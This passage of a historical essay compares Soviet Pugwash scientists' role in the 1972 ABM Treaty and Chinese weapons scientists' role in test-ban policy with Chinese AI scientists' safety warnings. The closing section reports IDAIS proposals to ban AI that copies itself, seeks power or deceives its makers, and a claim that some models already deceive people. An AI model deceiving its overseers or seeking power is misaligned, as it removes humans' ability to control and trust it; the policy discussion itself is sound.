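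| Perfect interceptors, decoys added | 20 warheads and 180 decoys | 100 | 10 on average |
| Interceptors miss half the time, warheads added | 120 warheads | 100 | 70 on average |

The example assumes that the decoys are convincing. A defence would do better against an enemy with few missiles and poor decoys, and Ruina accepted that a light American system might work against China.

The system the Soviet Union was building around Moscow had the weakness the Americans described. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes it as designed for only six or seven incoming missiles. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, wrote that a "very small number of missiles" with decoys and chaff (material that confuses radar) could probably overwhelm it. The US Strategic Air Command nevertheless planned massive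 nuclear strikes on the anti-missile sites, so the defence led the United States to assign extra warheads to them.

### Refusals in Moscow, 1964 to 1967

A US official also brought the proposal to Soviet attention. On 16 January 1964, eleven days before the Udaipur conference opened, William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Foster argued that both countries could do without a major missile defence, which he expected to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The former Soviet negotiator Yuri Nazarkin quotes this from Dobrynin's memoirs in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. The passage mentions cost but not decoys, so the scientists at Udaipur may have heard a fuller argument than Dobrynin did.

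Soviet officials answered that "defense is moral and offense is immoral". The country had lost millions of civilians in the Second World War, and its leaders would have found it hard to explain to the survivors why they had promised to leave cities open to attack. Millionshchikov defended the official position at Udaipur. That November, the Soviet Union paraded a new interceptor missile that Western analysts called Galosh.

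Millionshchikov brought the generals' questions to the next meeting, in Venice, and Rotblat told Spencer that "a little later we managed to convince him". Rotblat was speaking some thirty years later, and his dates are unreliable. He wrongly put the Indian meeting in 1965 and misdated the death of Millionshchikov, who died on 27 May 1973, less than three months after Artsimovich. Neither Soviet scientist lived to write about the treaty at leisure, so what they did in Moscow is known mainly from other people.

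If Millionshchikov had been arguing the American case against missile defences in Moscow since 1965, he had not persuaded the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, by June 1967. That month Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that missile defences could provoke an arms race, or even a first strike against the country that built them. Kosygin rejected this, according to *ABM treaty*, an unsigned encyclopaedia article. The article is a weak source for a private conversation, though a refusal fits the official Soviet line at the time.

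In July 1967 Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership, urging it to accept the American offer that both countries forgo defences against a massive missile attack. He also asked permission to publish an accompanying article in the Soviet press. The leadership refused, and the article stayed unpublished. Sakharov could not attend Pugwash meetings, but he knew from his own work what warheads could do. His letter suggests that a Soviet weapons designer could reach the American scientists' conclusion without meeting them, although he was responding to an American offer. The refusal shows how little his expertise influenced the leaders while they still wanted a defence.

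### Three days in Moscow

The SADS group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist who led the American side, regretted that the two groups had not kept in close contact over the previous three years.

Officials in Washington were unsure why the Soviet scientists had agreed to meet. An official at the National Security Council (1967) called the agreement a "sign of interest" but thought it might be a "fishing expedition" before official talks. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), most of the travellers thought the best result would be getting Moscow to open official talks. Garthoff was among the officials who briefed the travellers on 5 December, so his later footnote has some authority, but he saw these contacts from the American side.

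The Americans arrived in Moscow after failing to persuade their own government not to build missile defences. The US government had decided that year to build Sentinel, a light defence with 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, told the Soviet scientists that he and Ruina had advised against missile defence. Ruina explained that Soviet work on defences had made it hard for American opponents to stop Sentinel and had encouraged the development of missiles with several warheads each. George Rathjens, another of the Americans, conceded that his country might be overreacting.

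The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, an American record of the meeting, is better evidence of Millionshchikov's position than Rotblat's recollection. Millionshchikov recalled that the Soviet side had opposed Ruina's 1964 proposal without seeing a need to analyse it, assuming that any ban on defences would also have to deal with offensive missiles. The Americans now wanted to discuss both together, and he welcomed this as a change in *their* views. He was also interested in how to keep missile defences "thin".

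But Millionshchikov did not think the proposal was ready for his government. He said that if he recommended it to a Soviet leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. He evidently expected to be able to reach a leader, but he does not sound as if he had already persuaded his government.

Other Soviet participants were less encouraging. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer, called missile defence "perfectly moral" and objected that a system too small to affect the strategic balance would be a "cobweb". Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, argued that designers would go on improving missiles whether or not anyone built defences, though he accepted that defences could affect the number of missiles.

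Artsimovich spoke longest about Vietnam, the spread of nuclear weapons and the Soviet need for scientific computers. His only recorded comment on missile defence was that the Soviet side did not distinguish between thin and thick systems, and that whoever had introduced the distinction should perhaps have given it more thought. When Spencer later suggested to Rotblat that Artsimovich had helped persuade the Soviet government, Rotblat agreed, but he talked about Artsimovich's independence at Pugwash meetings and did not describe anything Artsimovich had told a Soviet leader.

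The Soviet scientists may have held back some of their views because officials were present. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Shchukin as a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production. Silent observers sat behind the Soviet scientists, among them a colonel general from the General Staff, another senior member of the commission and a KGB colonel from the Academy. The Archive also identifies an observer named Sokolov as the first deputy defence minister. This identification is less certain, because the American record gives only his surname, which is common, and Rotblat remembered a KGB man called Sokolov at Pugwash.

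Because these people were in the room, the Soviet weapons establishment could hear the American argument without relying on Millionshchikov or Artsimovich to pass it on. This makes it more likely that the argument reached decision-makers in time, but harder to credit the two academicians.

The discussion also anticipated the terms of the treaty. Doty suggested that both countries might have the same number of interceptors and radars, too few to upset the strategic balance. Kapitsa proposed calling this a "mini-system". The 1972 treaty allowed each country 100 interceptors at each of two sites. But equal numbers are an obvious basis for a deal between rivals, so the negotiators could have thought of them without help.

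### From refusal to treaty

Johnson pressed for official talks, but the Soviet leaders tied them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. On 1 July 1968 the two governments announced that they intended to negotiate on strategic arms. In August, just before they were due to announce formal talks and a summit, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The negotiations opened in November 1969, under President Richard Nixon.

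Accounts differ on what the Soviet delegation wanted when the talks began. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, whom Nazarkin quotes, recalled that Washington mainly wanted to limit defences, while Moscow wanted to limit offensive weapons, in which the Americans had a large lead. On this account, the scientists had not yet persuaded Moscow to limit defences. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of track II dialogue, holds that Soviet negotiators proposed extensive limits on defences and that the scientists' discussions had made this possible. By the end of 1970 the Soviet delegation was seeking an agreement on missile defences alone, which supports the case study's account of the Soviet position but not its claim about the scientists' influence.

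In May 1971 the two sides agreed to work towards a permanent treaty on defences and some limits on offensive weapons at the same time. The final package included the ban on nationwide defences that American scientists had first proposed, and it dealt with offence and defence together, as Soviet scientists had asked from the beginning. Each side moved towards the other between 1964 and 1972, which accounts of Soviet "conversion" tend to leave out.

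### Millionshchikov's own verdict

On 24 September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, Millionshchikov had a draft report on 15 years of Soviet participation in Pugwash ready for the Academy's Presidium. Slides from Evangelista's 2023 talk reproduce its claim that governments had examined several Pugwash proposals and used them to work out treaties. Millionshchikov listed six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the interim agreement on offensive missiles signed with it, the partial test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

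The report is valuable because it is a Soviet document written within months of the treaty. But Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee and was reporting on his own work to the body that supervised it. He also credits Pugwash with almost every arms control treaty of the decade. That is suspiciously generous, and it gives historians little help in deciding where Pugwash mattered. The evidence that scientists changed Khrushchev's mind on the partial test ban is weak, and at the Moscow meeting in 1967 the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that no Pugwash proposal had been put into effect.

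His claim is also limited. He wrote that governments had used Pugwash proposals, which could be true even if they would have signed the same treaties without them. The passages Evangelista quotes do not mention a conversation with Kosygin or a paper sent to the Politburo.

Later scientists made the stronger claim. In *How They Ended an Arms Race* (Peace Magazine, 2025), von Hippel paraphrased the 1983 open letter from Velikhov's group as saying that the earlier discussions had "led to the 1972 Treaty". The physicists wanted to revive those discussions, and crediting them with the treaty gave officials a good reason to let the physicists meet.

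### Persuasion, American ideas or Soviet interest

Supporters of the network explanation argue that Soviet scientists learned the American case for limiting missile defences at Pugwash, repeated it to their superiors and gradually made it respectable. Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* is the fullest statement of this view, and Kraft and colleagues describe it as the only in-depth study to place the Soviet Pugwash group in international politics. Kubbig (1996) called the scientists' work a "historical success" in the subtitle of *Communicators in the Cold War*. Kubbig (1998) later wrote that previously neglected sources showed the importance of Pugwash as a forum but also its limitations.

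This explanation accounts well for how Soviet specialists came to know the argument years before official talks began, but less well for when Soviet leaders accepted it. Moscow had heard the argument by January 1964, and its premier still rejected it in 1967. The leaders changed their minds after Washington had decided to build its own defence, and persuasion alone does not explain why they then accepted an argument that had failed for three years.

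The political scientist Emanuel Adler argues in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) that the decisive epistemic community was a national one, made up of American physicists, economists and strategists who developed a theory of arms control in the late 1950s and early 1960s. They reasoned that two nuclear powers would be safer if neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation, and that defending cities could threaten that balance. In Adler's account, the American government adopted the theory as its basis for negotiation, and the theory then spread to the Soviet Union.

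Adler's account fits the events of January 1964, when an American official and American scientists took similar proposals to Soviet counterparts within two weeks. Adler also doesn't need to show that Artsimovich or Millionshchikov personally persuaded anyone, since the idea could have reached Moscow through diplomats, publications or McNamara's speeches. But his account makes American policy look more settled than it was. McNamara argued against missile defence at Glassboro in June 1967 and announced Sentinel that September. Adler also has to explain why Soviet leaders adopted a foreign theory when they did. He lists several other Soviet motives for signing an arms control treaty, and some would have been strong enough without the theory. His evidence is also not wholly independent of the network account, since his notes on the 1964 discussions cite von Hippel's article.

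The Soviet Union also had material reasons to sign. According to Adler, its leaders saw that the Americans had a strong lead in technology, and that missiles with several separately aimed warheads would soon multiply the targets any defence would face. They wanted to confirm their new parity with the United States, improve relations with the West and free up money for the civilian economy. A treaty would stop the Americans from building a better defence than the one around Moscow, which worked poorly.

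Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that both governments used arms control to preserve their dominance and reduce the risk of war as other countries acquired nuclear weapons and allies grew restless. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Nixon's officials valued the treaty as a check on the Soviet nuclear threat.

Soviet interest best explains the timing, because the American programme and the approach of parity both came after Kosygin's refusal. It explains less well how leaders came to see their interest differently. Cost and technical weakness were already arguments against a large Soviet defence in 1964, and Moscow went on building. A state that fears its rival's technology can also respond by working harder on its own. To prefer a treaty, Soviet leaders had to believe that more spending would not produce a reliable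 defence, and that a ban would leave them safer than a race. American scientists had been telling their Soviet colleagues both points, but Soviet engineers could have learned the first from their own tests.

The timing of changes in Soviet military thinking fits both a military and a scientific explanation for Moscow's decision to limit missile defences. Adler's notes record a disagreement between two specialists over when the important shift in doctrine occurred. One dated it to the end of 1966, the other to 1964 and 1965. Adler favours the earlier date because Soviet journals were already discussing such changes then. Pugwash took up missile defence in the same period.

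On the present evidence, Soviet interest probably explains the decision to sign, and the scientists' meetings probably explain some of the understanding that made a treaty easier to design. The argument itself reached the third degree of access, because senior military officials were exposed to it before the decision. Millionshchikov probably reached that degree too, if Rotblat was right about the generals' questions. There is still no dated evidence that a leader heard Artsimovich on the subject, and influence by either man remains unproven. The Pugwash case study, though sympathetic to the scientists, also doubts that their discussions were necessary for the treaty.

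### Documents that could decide the matter

Kraft and colleagues note that many of the relevant sources are still classified. The most useful find would be a memorandum from between 1964 and 1969 in which Millionshchikov or Artsimovich set out the American argument to the Central Committee or the Military-Industrial Commission and recommended limits. A leader's note in the margin, or a later order that repeated the memorandum's reasoning, would make a strong case for influence. The case would be stronger if the Defence Ministry had advised the opposite.

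Minutes of the Politburo's discussions before the talks opened could also help. If members spoke about decoys and about defences provoking more missiles, researchers would then need to find out who had briefed them. Briefings based on American speeches and official proposals would support Adler's account. If the papers dealt mostly with failed tests, rising costs and Sentinel, and the engineers had reached their conclusions without using the American scientists' work, there would be little reason to credit the network with Moscow's decision.

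Shchukin and the General Staff's observer presumably reported on the December 1967 meeting, and their reports could show whether the military heard anything new. Recordings of SADS meetings may also exist. Garwin remembered that all the Soviet participants sometimes left a meeting while the Americans kept talking among themselves. Velikhov assured the Americans that no word would be missed, which Garwin took to mean that someone was taping them. He hoped the tapes had survived. The tapes would show what the scientists said to one another, but a historian would still need to know who in Moscow listened to them.

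## Whether Chinese weapons scientists used their access for restraint

The scientists who built China's nuclear weapons had the standing that Yao lacks, and they worked under the same one-party system. If standing and access were enough to make scientists a force for restraint, we should see that restraint in China's decisions on nuclear testing.

### Physicists who came home

Many of these scientists had trained in the West. Wang, in *The Cold War and the Reshaping of Transnational Science in China*, cites a survey of scientists and engineers who returned from study abroad between 1879 and 1949, about two-thirds of whom had been in the United States. In 1946 the Nationalist government sent Zhu Guangya, later the technical leader of the bomb project, and a few other students there to learn how to make atomic bombs. American secrecy rules made that impossible, so he took a doctorate in nuclear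 physics at the University of Michigan and went home in 1950, after the Communists had taken power.

According to Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019), Zhu was the project's chief organiser from the late 1950s and gave technical recommendations to Premier Zhou Enlai and Marshal Nie Rongzhen in person. His job therefore gave him the third degree of access, as Kurchatov's did in Moscow.

Zhou first asked Zhu about arms control in 1963, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. In a report titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", Zhu argued that the Americans and Soviets had already done most of the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China still had to make its first tests in the atmosphere. He advised the government to master underground testing quickly, since it was more secret, spread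 less fallout and produced data that tests in the air could not. The government put him in charge of that work. His verdict also suited official policy. When China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, Beijing dismissed the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026).

Early contacts with American scientists went badly. At the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow, Jerome Wiesner told Zhou Peiyuan, the American-trained physicist who led the Chinese delegation, that he was a close friend of Kennedy's and wanted contacts with China. Wang's *U.S.-China scientific exchange* relates that before the Chinese could respond, they read Wiesner's conference paper, which urged Washington and Moscow to work together to contain a militant China.

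Scientific visits resumed after President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972. At a dinner in Washington in January 1979, Harold Agnew, the director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, met Wang Ganchang, the physicist who had led the experimental work on China's bomb. Agnew knew him as K. C. Wang and did not realize who he was. When Agnew said his interest was "defense science", Wang replied, "Oh, well, that's nice." Siegfried Hecker, who later ran the same laboratory, tells the story in his memoir, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026).

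### Two proposals in 1986

On 3 March 1986 Wang Ganchang and three other senior scientists sent Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, a letter titled "Proposals on Tracking the Development of the World's Strategic High Technology". Wang Daheng, a specialist in optics, had drafted it. The other signatories were Chen Fangyun, who worked on radio electronics, and Yang Jiachi, who worked on space technology and automatic control. According to *863计划* (Liu 2019), an anniversary article on the programme that followed the letter, they had spent more than a month revising the text.

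The United States had announced its missile defence programme, Western Europe had started a joint research programme called Eureka, and Japan had a ten-year plan for science. The four scientists feared that China would fall permanently behind. Two days later Deng wrote on their letter that the matter needed a quick decision. More than 200 experts then worked on the details for about six months. According to Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, the Central Committee and the State Council issued an outline on 18 November covering biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. The programme became known as 863, after the year and month of the letter.

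This is one of the best cases for scientists' influence in China, because the scientists raised the subject themselves and Deng gave his instruction almost at once. He had been calling science a productive force since 1978, so they did not have to change his general aims. They probably had more influence on when the programme began and what it covered than on whether China would invest in advanced technology. Both accounts are celebratory and do not mention any ministry or official who may have opposed the programme.

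Velikhov and his colleagues faced the same American missile defence programme and advised Gorbachev not to match it. The Chinese scientists used news of this and other foreign programmes to argue that China should do more research and development. They did not ask for weapons in orbit, and much of what they wanted had civilian uses.

The second proposal concerned nuclear tests. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping decided that China would stop testing in the atmosphere. Wang writes that Deng acted under international pressure and overruled the people in charge of the weapons programme. China had not held an atmospheric test since 1980, so the decision had little immediate effect, but it showed the weapons scientists that foreign politics could suddenly change their work. They reasoned that the Americans were close to the theoretical limit of warhead design and could soon accept a ban on underground tests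 as well. Zhu and his colleagues persuaded the government to speed up underground testing before such a ban.

Chinese tributes usually credit this advice to Deng Jiaxian, a weapons designer who was dying of cancer and was not related to the leader, and Yu Min, the chief designer of the hydrogen bomb. Wang relies here on a biography of Zhu by his relatives. Both versions could be true, since the designers may have written a proposal that Zhu took to the leadership. A dated copy with the leaders' comments would show who persuaded whom.

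The scientists probably had some influence on this decision too. Deng Xiaoping had just overruled the weapons programme, so they couldn't count on his agreement, but they were asking him to speed up testing that China was already doing. That same year, by contrast, Gorbachev's test moratorium was in force and Velikhov was helping Americans set up seismometers near the Soviet test site.

### Why the bomb designers talked to Americans

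The 1986 decision also gave Chinese weapons scientists a reason to study arms control. Wang thinks they wanted to know what agreements might be coming because these could affect their work, though some may also have wanted arms control for its own sake.

Their main American contact was Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who was advising China on a particle collider in Beijing. He also chaired the US National Academy of Sciences' committee on international security and arms control, which had been meeting Soviet scientists since the early 1980s. On 23 May 1988 he met about 30 Chinese participants in Beijing, among them Yu Min. The only other American there was a student taking notes. Panofsky had called the guest list "somewhat frightening" in his diary because so many of the guests worked on nuclear weapons.

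Panofsky told them that American academics had helped persuade the Soviet Union to accept limits on missile defences, as an example of what such talks could achieve. The evidence for that claim is weak, but he had a better argument for his audience, that the ABM Treaty made it easier for China's small nuclear force to deter an attack. When someone asked whether his committee's advice influenced the American government, he said he could not be certain.

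The Chinese scientists' technical arguments suited their country's interests. One of them preferred a quota, under which each nuclear state could conduct a limited number of tests, because China still had to check that its weapons were reliable. At a second meeting that October, the weapons physicist Hu Side explained why a ban on large tests alone would achieve little. Designers had most trouble with a hydrogen bomb's primary, the first stage, which sets off the main explosion. Its yield was usually below ten kilotons, so they could keep testing it under a ten-kiloton limit. Hu proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union cut their tests to one, two or three a year. China conducted about 46 tests between October 1964 and July 1996, or about three every two years, while the United States conducted 1,054 and the Soviet Union 715. A similar quota for every country would have forced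 the superpowers to cut back sharply but let China continue at about its usual rate.

Zhu stayed away from the formal sessions in 1988, but the decision to continue depended largely on him. T. D. Lee, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist in New York who had gone to America with Zhu in 1946, arranged a lunch between Zhu and Panofsky. Zhu mentioned the "political sensitivity" of setting up a Chinese committee and promised to do his best. He then had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission. During the October meeting Hu and his colleagues reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. When Panofsky tried to brief him at the closing banquet, Zhu showed little interest in the details, presumably because he had already heard them.

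The Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control formed in 1991 as a permanent counterpart to Panofsky's committee, with Zhu as chairman. All its members were government employees. Soviet Pugwash delegates had also received instructions, but theirs came from the Party, and they had to take anything they learned abroad to officials above them. An argument that convinced Hu could reach the head of the weapons programme the same evening, which gave foreign scientists an unusually direct route to a closed leadership. But the people best placed to pass on the case for a test ban ran the programme it would restrict.

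Zhu did come to talk like his American colleagues. At a meeting in Irvine, California, in October 1991, he said that "the military significance of nuclear weapons has been exaggerated" and that their only purpose should be to deter other countries from using theirs. This was close to China's official pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, so he was not dissenting. In a paper he co-wrote in 1992, he argued that new weapons usually start another round of an arms race, and that scientists should tell decision-makers when countermeasures would make a weapon pointless. Velikhov's group had made much the same point about missile defence.

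### What the weapons laboratories exchanged

Chinese and American weapons scientists also visited each other's laboratories. The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to the Chinese weapons programme. In June 1990 he arranged for five Americans to visit the Lop Nur test site in western China. Their hosts knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis. According to The Foreign Service Journal, what American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese explosions more accurately.

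Hecker went to China twice in 1994 and proposed broad scientific cooperation, including work on weapons safety. American officials worried about spying and mostly limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and securing nuclear material. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated a system in Beijing for guarding and tracking such material. Hecker believes that this work, and later cooperation with China's civilian institutes, made Chinese nuclear sites much more secure.

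Restraint was a small part of the Chinese weapons scientists' work. Hu later told Hecker that only about 100 of the 20,000 people at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, worked on protecting nuclear material and similar tasks. The academy's main job was to keep warheads reliable without testing them, and for that it wanted cooperation in basic science. Hecker concluded that the Chinese had been more interested in how American laboratories trained people and combined experiments with computer models than in particular American designs. They later rebuilt their own weapons academy along similar lines.

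The exchanges ended in 1999, when the Cox Report, a congressional inquiry, accused China of stealing designs for American warheads. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secret information by spying, but had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and promoted the exchanges, has an interest in defending them. The Jeremiah panel had less reason to defend them, but it also advised the government not to give up scientific contacts.

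### The last tests and the treaty

When the United States moved towards a complete test ban in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues persuaded the Chinese government to begin a second accelerated series of tests. Others in China were also preparing for a ban. In *克林顿政府对中国核试验可能产生的影响*, an article in Fudan University's journal, Shen (1993) warned that President Clinton's policy and pressure from countries without nuclear weapons might affect China's tests, and discussed how Beijing could respond.

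In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, a senior official of the weapons academy, told Hecker he was certain that China would sign a test ban, but only after a few more tests. When Hecker returned in October, his hosts said they needed these tests to make their weapons safer. On 7 October, while Hu Side was entertaining Hecker's delegation in Sichuan, the academy exploded a device at Lop Nur. Hecker did not know about the test at the time, but he later read in a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang that it had demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which would eventually help China put several on one missile. The explanation about safety was incomplete but true, since China's final test, on 29 July 1996, included a type of explosive less likely to go off by accident.

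Zhang's book is an important source on these tests, but it depends on what Chinese participants have chosen to publish. The Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026) says former employees of the programme began publishing personal accounts in the 1990s. CISAC's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025), a Stanford research centre's summary of the book, says Zhang uses new Chinese sources to show that China could make smaller and lighter warheads than some people had thought. Veterans can safely write about such achievements, but a scientist who had argued against a test would have found it much harder to publish the story, so the record may understate how often scientists objected.

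Hours after the final test, the government announced a moratorium. In September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it has not ratified. By 1994 the scientists were already treating signing as more or less settled, and their known advice was about how many tests to finish first.

The military's position is harder to establish. A defence commission whose leaders included a general oversaw the weapons programme, and the armed forces stood to gain from lighter warheads, so they had good reason to want the tests. Scholars who interviewed Chinese officials have reported reluctance to sign in both the armed forces and the weapons institutes, but the leadership's discussions remain secret.

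The diplomatic pressure was more visible. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, agreed that negotiators should complete a test ban by the end of 1996. After France held its last test in January 1996, China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing. Refusing to sign would have isolated it, including from the developing countries whose support it wanted.

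### Learning or adaptation

In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston set out the main question about this change, which is whether China learned or adapted. A government adapts when it changes its methods but keeps its aims and its beliefs about what makes it secure. It learns when those beliefs change, for example if its leaders come to think that building more weapons could make their country less safe. Johnston found that adaptation explained most of China's growing involvement in arms control up to the mid-1990s.

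The testing record supports his view. Chinese weapons scientists took up arms control after a political decision had surprised them, and twice responded to the prospect of a ban by testing faster. Foreign ideas and pressure could also reach China through official diplomacy. Medeiros (2001) writes in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* that American and Chinese officials began discussing arms control in the early 1980s, several years before Panofsky's first meeting with the bomb designers.

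Participants in the scientists' meetings give them more credit. Wang quotes the American physicist Richard Garwin, who listed China's signing of the test ban among their important achievements. Panofsky thought they had probably also helped persuade China to give up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers had hoped to use for work such as excavation. His main opponent in the talks, the physicist He Zuoxiu, changed his mind, but said he had concluded for himself that the pollution would be unacceptable. China's negotiators kept asking for an exemption until June 1996, long after the scientists had first discussed it, so any effect Panofsky's argument had was slow.

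There is better evidence that the meetings changed the experts. Zhu made arms control physics a field of study in China and began training students in it. Wang credits the two committees' meetings with helping to train several generations of specialists, who gave China a group with a professional interest in arms control. Some of them may have accepted the American ideas completely. But there is no published case of Zhu or his senior colleagues advising China's leaders against a test or weapon the leaders wanted. Kurchatov and Sakharov both gave Soviet leaders such advice but failed to persuade them.

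Adaptation does not fully explain why China signed. The treaty left it with data from about 46 tests, against more than a thousand for the United States, and Hecker thinks this still limits the warheads it can build. In his later book *Social States* (2008), Johnston gave more weight to China's concern for its international standing. Its leaders could sign because they wanted other countries to see them as responsible, even if their beliefs about security had not changed. This seems the best explanation for why China signed, though the scientists' advice better explains why it waited until it had finished its tests.

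Some scholars question whether China should be judged by how far it came to agree with Americans. *Keeping Pace with the Times*, published in *International Security*, examines China's own arms control tradition alongside its nuclear learning. Jeffrey Lewis's doctoral dissertation, *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, traces China's small nuclear force to a belief that a few weapons were enough to deter an attack. On that view, China's leaders had practised a kind of restraint that foreign scientists did not need to teach them.

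Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, calls China's nuclear restraint a myth that hides the dangers of its growing arsenal. Hecker estimates that China has perhaps 600 warheads today, after decades with a few hundred, and the American government expects more than 1,000 by 2030. If the specialists Zhu trained tried to prevent this build-up, they failed. The earlier restraint may still have been real, since leaders can change their minds about how many weapons they need.

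China's weapons scientists learned from foreigners that a test ban was coming, and used the warning to get more tests done first. They also used what they learned to help China take part in arms control. In AI, Yao's former students could likewise use what they learn from foreign colleagues to make models safer or simply more powerful. So far, China's leaders have asked for more powerful models much more often than for safer ones.

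## Whether scientists' warnings have shaped Chinese AI policy

Xi Jinping and China's best-known AI scientists now warn in similar words about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must not slip out of human control. Yao and Zhang had been signing statements about that danger since 2023, and a committee that Xue chaired had written about human control in 2021. The scientists may have brought the idea into official policy, or officials may have reached it through their own concern for order and security. The dates and wording of the documents make influence more likely in some cases than in others, and the rules that companies must obey are the best test of whether the idea has had any practical effect.

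### What the scientists agreed

Yao and Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, just before a British government summit on AI. In the statement from that meeting, IDAIS (2023) warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. Four more meetings followed. The table draws on the dialogues' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*; the lists of names in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*; and an account of the London meeting from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). A "red line" is something developers must never let an AI system do.

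| Meeting | Main demands | Signatories from China include |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Compulsory registration and outside audits of powerful models; immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines; a third of companies' AI research budgets for safety | Yao, Zhang, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, Zeng, and managers from Zhipu and ByteDance |
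| Venice, September 2024 | Evidence of safety before developers release the most capable models; international plans for emergencies; research on verification | Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, and Zhipu's chief scientist |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory testing and monitoring, because some models already deceive people; global red lines that outsiders can verify | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, and two staff of the industry ministry's think tank |
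| London, April 2026 | Tests, and delays where needed, for models that could help with cyberattacks; safeguards against biological misuse | Yao, Zhang |

Zhang also took part in the Venice meeting, but only one of the two published lists includes him among the signatories.

The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), contained the most detailed proposals. The scientists proposed that a developer whose model passes a set level of capability should submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve it before the developer trained the model further or released it. The scientists also wanted research into ways for one country to check another's claims about its models, much as seismologists once checked claims about nuclear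 tests.

By 2026 the scientists were more worried about the near future. In London they predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and companies to agree in a legal compact on which capabilities should trigger tests and a delayed release. They thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall.

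That recommendation would hurt China more than most countries, because its leading companies release many of their models openly. Fu Ying had defended open release in a February 2025 newspaper article that Singer and colleagues describe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find faults, and she directly challenged Bengio on the point. The Chinese signatories agree that people could lose control of AI, but they may not agree on what Chinese companies should give up to prevent it.

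Yao and Xue also co-wrote "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" with Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others. It circulated from October 2023 and appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024. They warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". They also asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the same share as in the first IDAIS statement (Sheehan, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, 2024).

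At the Beijing meeting the scientists wrote that cooperation between scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. On the second day they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the dialogues' website. They met officials again after the Shanghai meeting in 2025. Through these meetings, the joint proposals probably reached people with some part in AI policy while that policy was still taking shape. But the website is the organisers' own account and does not name the officials, so the meetings do not establish that China's leaders heard the scientists in person.

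### How "human control" entered official language

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and senior Party figures had said for years that AI should be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan reads this phrase as mainly about national security and state control of the technology. "Controllable" can also mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. An official who calls for safe and controllable AI may therefore not be thinking about the risk of humans losing control of it.

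In September 2021 Xue's expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology issued "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". One of its six norms was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Outside experts wrote this text themselves, and their wording was more specific than the old slogan because it put humans in control and did not mention the state. But the norms were only guidance from a single ministry's committee and did not bind companies.

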